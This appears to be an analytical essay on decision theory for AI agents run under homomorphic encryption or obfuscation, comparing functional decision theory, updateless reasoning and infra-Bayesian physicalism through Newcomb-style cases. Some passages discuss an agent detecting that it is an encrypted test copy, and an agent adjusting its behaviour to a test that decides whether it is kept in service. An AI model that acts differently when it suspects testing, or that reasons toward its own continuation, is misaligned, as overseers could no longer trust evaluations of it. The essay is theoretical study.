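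Encryption makes it easy to see how theories of choice differ in Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses a common argument that you should take only the closed box because you might be the simulation she uses to make her prediction. Suppose she ran this simulation under FHE and decrypted its choice.

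Consider an agent that counts only what its choice causes, and that wants its plain self to get as much money as possible. Let q be its credence that it is the encrypted simulation. If it is, leaving the open box causes the plain agent to gain $1 million. If it is not, taking the open box gains $1,000. It should therefore leave the open box if

q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,

which holds when q is more than 1/1,001. With one plain run and one simulation, counting runs equally gives q = 1/2, so it takes only the closed box. With a weight of 2^−128, it takes both. The predictor sees this when she decrypts the simulation's choice, leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 where it could have had $1 million.

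An agent that follows functional decision theory doesn't need q. The decrypted prediction depends on the same function as the agent's choice, so the agent takes only the closed box. A longer key makes the simulation harder to describe but doesn't change how much money the predictor puts in the box. Weighting an encrypted run by its description length is therefore a poor guide to how much its decision matters outside the run.

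False memories raise a related difficulty. An updateless agent decides in advance what it would do in every situation, including those in which its memories are false. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* rejects this as unfair, in line with its rule that an agent is responsible only for actions that follow a real history. Suppose the company starts an encrypted copy that remembers a fire alarm that never rang, decrypts the copy's actions, and uses the result to decide whether to keep the agent in service. An updateless agent would take this test into account when deciding how to respond to alarms. An IBP agent would do so only if the universe had also run the earlier steps that the copy remembers. If the company makes a copy from the plain run's memory at noon, that copy has a real past by this standard, because the plain run went through the morning.

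### An obfuscated agent

Obfuscating a program leaves its outputs readable, so the company could use the obfuscated agent to control a real robot. Suppose the agent decides to raise the robot's arm and sees through the camera that the arm goes up. If its criterion for running a program requires an easily found map from the machine's internal states to the program's, the agent has to conclude that its program is not running there, and that something else moves the arm and happens to match its decision every time. If it acted on this belief, it would have no reason to steer the robot away from a wall.

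To steer well, the agent only needs to know that the robot follows the function that its program computes. The company might have obfuscated a shortcut that gives the same outputs without the agent's detailed reasoning, but functional decision theory recommends the same action either way. Whether the detailed reasoning takes place matters only if the agent cares about the reasoning itself.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that the theory's advice is deeply indeterminate because there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. This objection is weaker when the advice doesn't depend on what happens inside the process. If a robot's outputs are visible, we can test whether its behaviour matches the agent's function without settling which algorithm it runs. If nobody will decrypt an encrypted run, an agent that cares only about outside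 effects gets the same advice whether or not the run implements the underlying algorithm. The objection still applies to an agent that values tidy simulated rooms, because that agent has to know how many there are.

### An agent that knows its own key

An encrypted agent can learn its own secret key the same way Alice does, from the encrypted key bits that the evaluator holds. An agent run unencrypted can receive the key only if somebody has a readable copy. So if an agent has long known the company's public key and trusts that nobody ever revealed the secret one, finding a matching secret key among its inputs is strong evidence that it is encrypted. This is consistent with encrypted and plain runs having identical traces on the same input, because the plain run does not receive the key.

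The evidence is worthless if the agent learns both keys at the same time, because anyone can generate a new key pair and show it to an agent that is running unencrypted. The agent cannot check which public key, if any, its own machine uses.

Knowing the key does not help the agent communicate, since its messages still leave as ciphertexts, but it affects the example of the 1,001 runs. If the agent's program had contained the thousand keys from the start, the plain run's memory would also contain them in readable form. The company then could not have destroyed every copy of the keys without wiping the plain machine. An agent in this position should include the keys in its model of the world, and the encrypted runs then count under IBP.

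### An agent that overlooks its encrypted copies

Suppose an agent locates itself in its model of the world by searching for physical states that can be efficiently mapped to its own state. It finds the plain run and misses the thousand encrypted ones, but there is a reasonable case that this is not a mistake. If nobody ever decrypts those runs, their outputs will never contradict the agent's predictions about the outside world. Limiting the search to efficient maps also protects the agent from endless speculation, because any disk full of random-looking data might contain an encrypted copy of it, and no efficient test could rule this out without the key. Kosoy's argument about Alice supports the same policy.

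But the agent can also use a machine's history as evidence of what it runs. The agent may have watched the company encrypt its program, or seen the bill for a thousand computers. From such evidence, it can infer that the computers are running its program, even though it cannot find itself in their memory. A disk of random data has no such history, so this reasoning does not commit the agent to seeing copies of itself everywhere.

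Overlooking copies can also lead to false predictions. Suppose each run ends by authorising a payment of £10, and the company turns out to have kept three of the keys. The agent expects its decision to cost £10, but once the company decrypts the three outputs, it costs £40. If this happens repeatedly, the agent will notice that three other payments always match its own, and its model won't explain why.

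The mistake is clearest when the agent applies its method to itself. All 1,001 runs reason the same way, so each concludes that it is the plain run, and a thousand of them are wrong. If the company then switches off the plain machine and tells the others, each of them will conclude that its program is not running anywhere. A defender of Kosoy's view can reply that nobody in the encrypted runs experiences anything, so nobody is mistaken. This reply does not help with a robot that has beliefs but no feelings. Anyone who guessed one of the keys could decrypt that machine's memory and find the steps by which it concluded that the program was not running.
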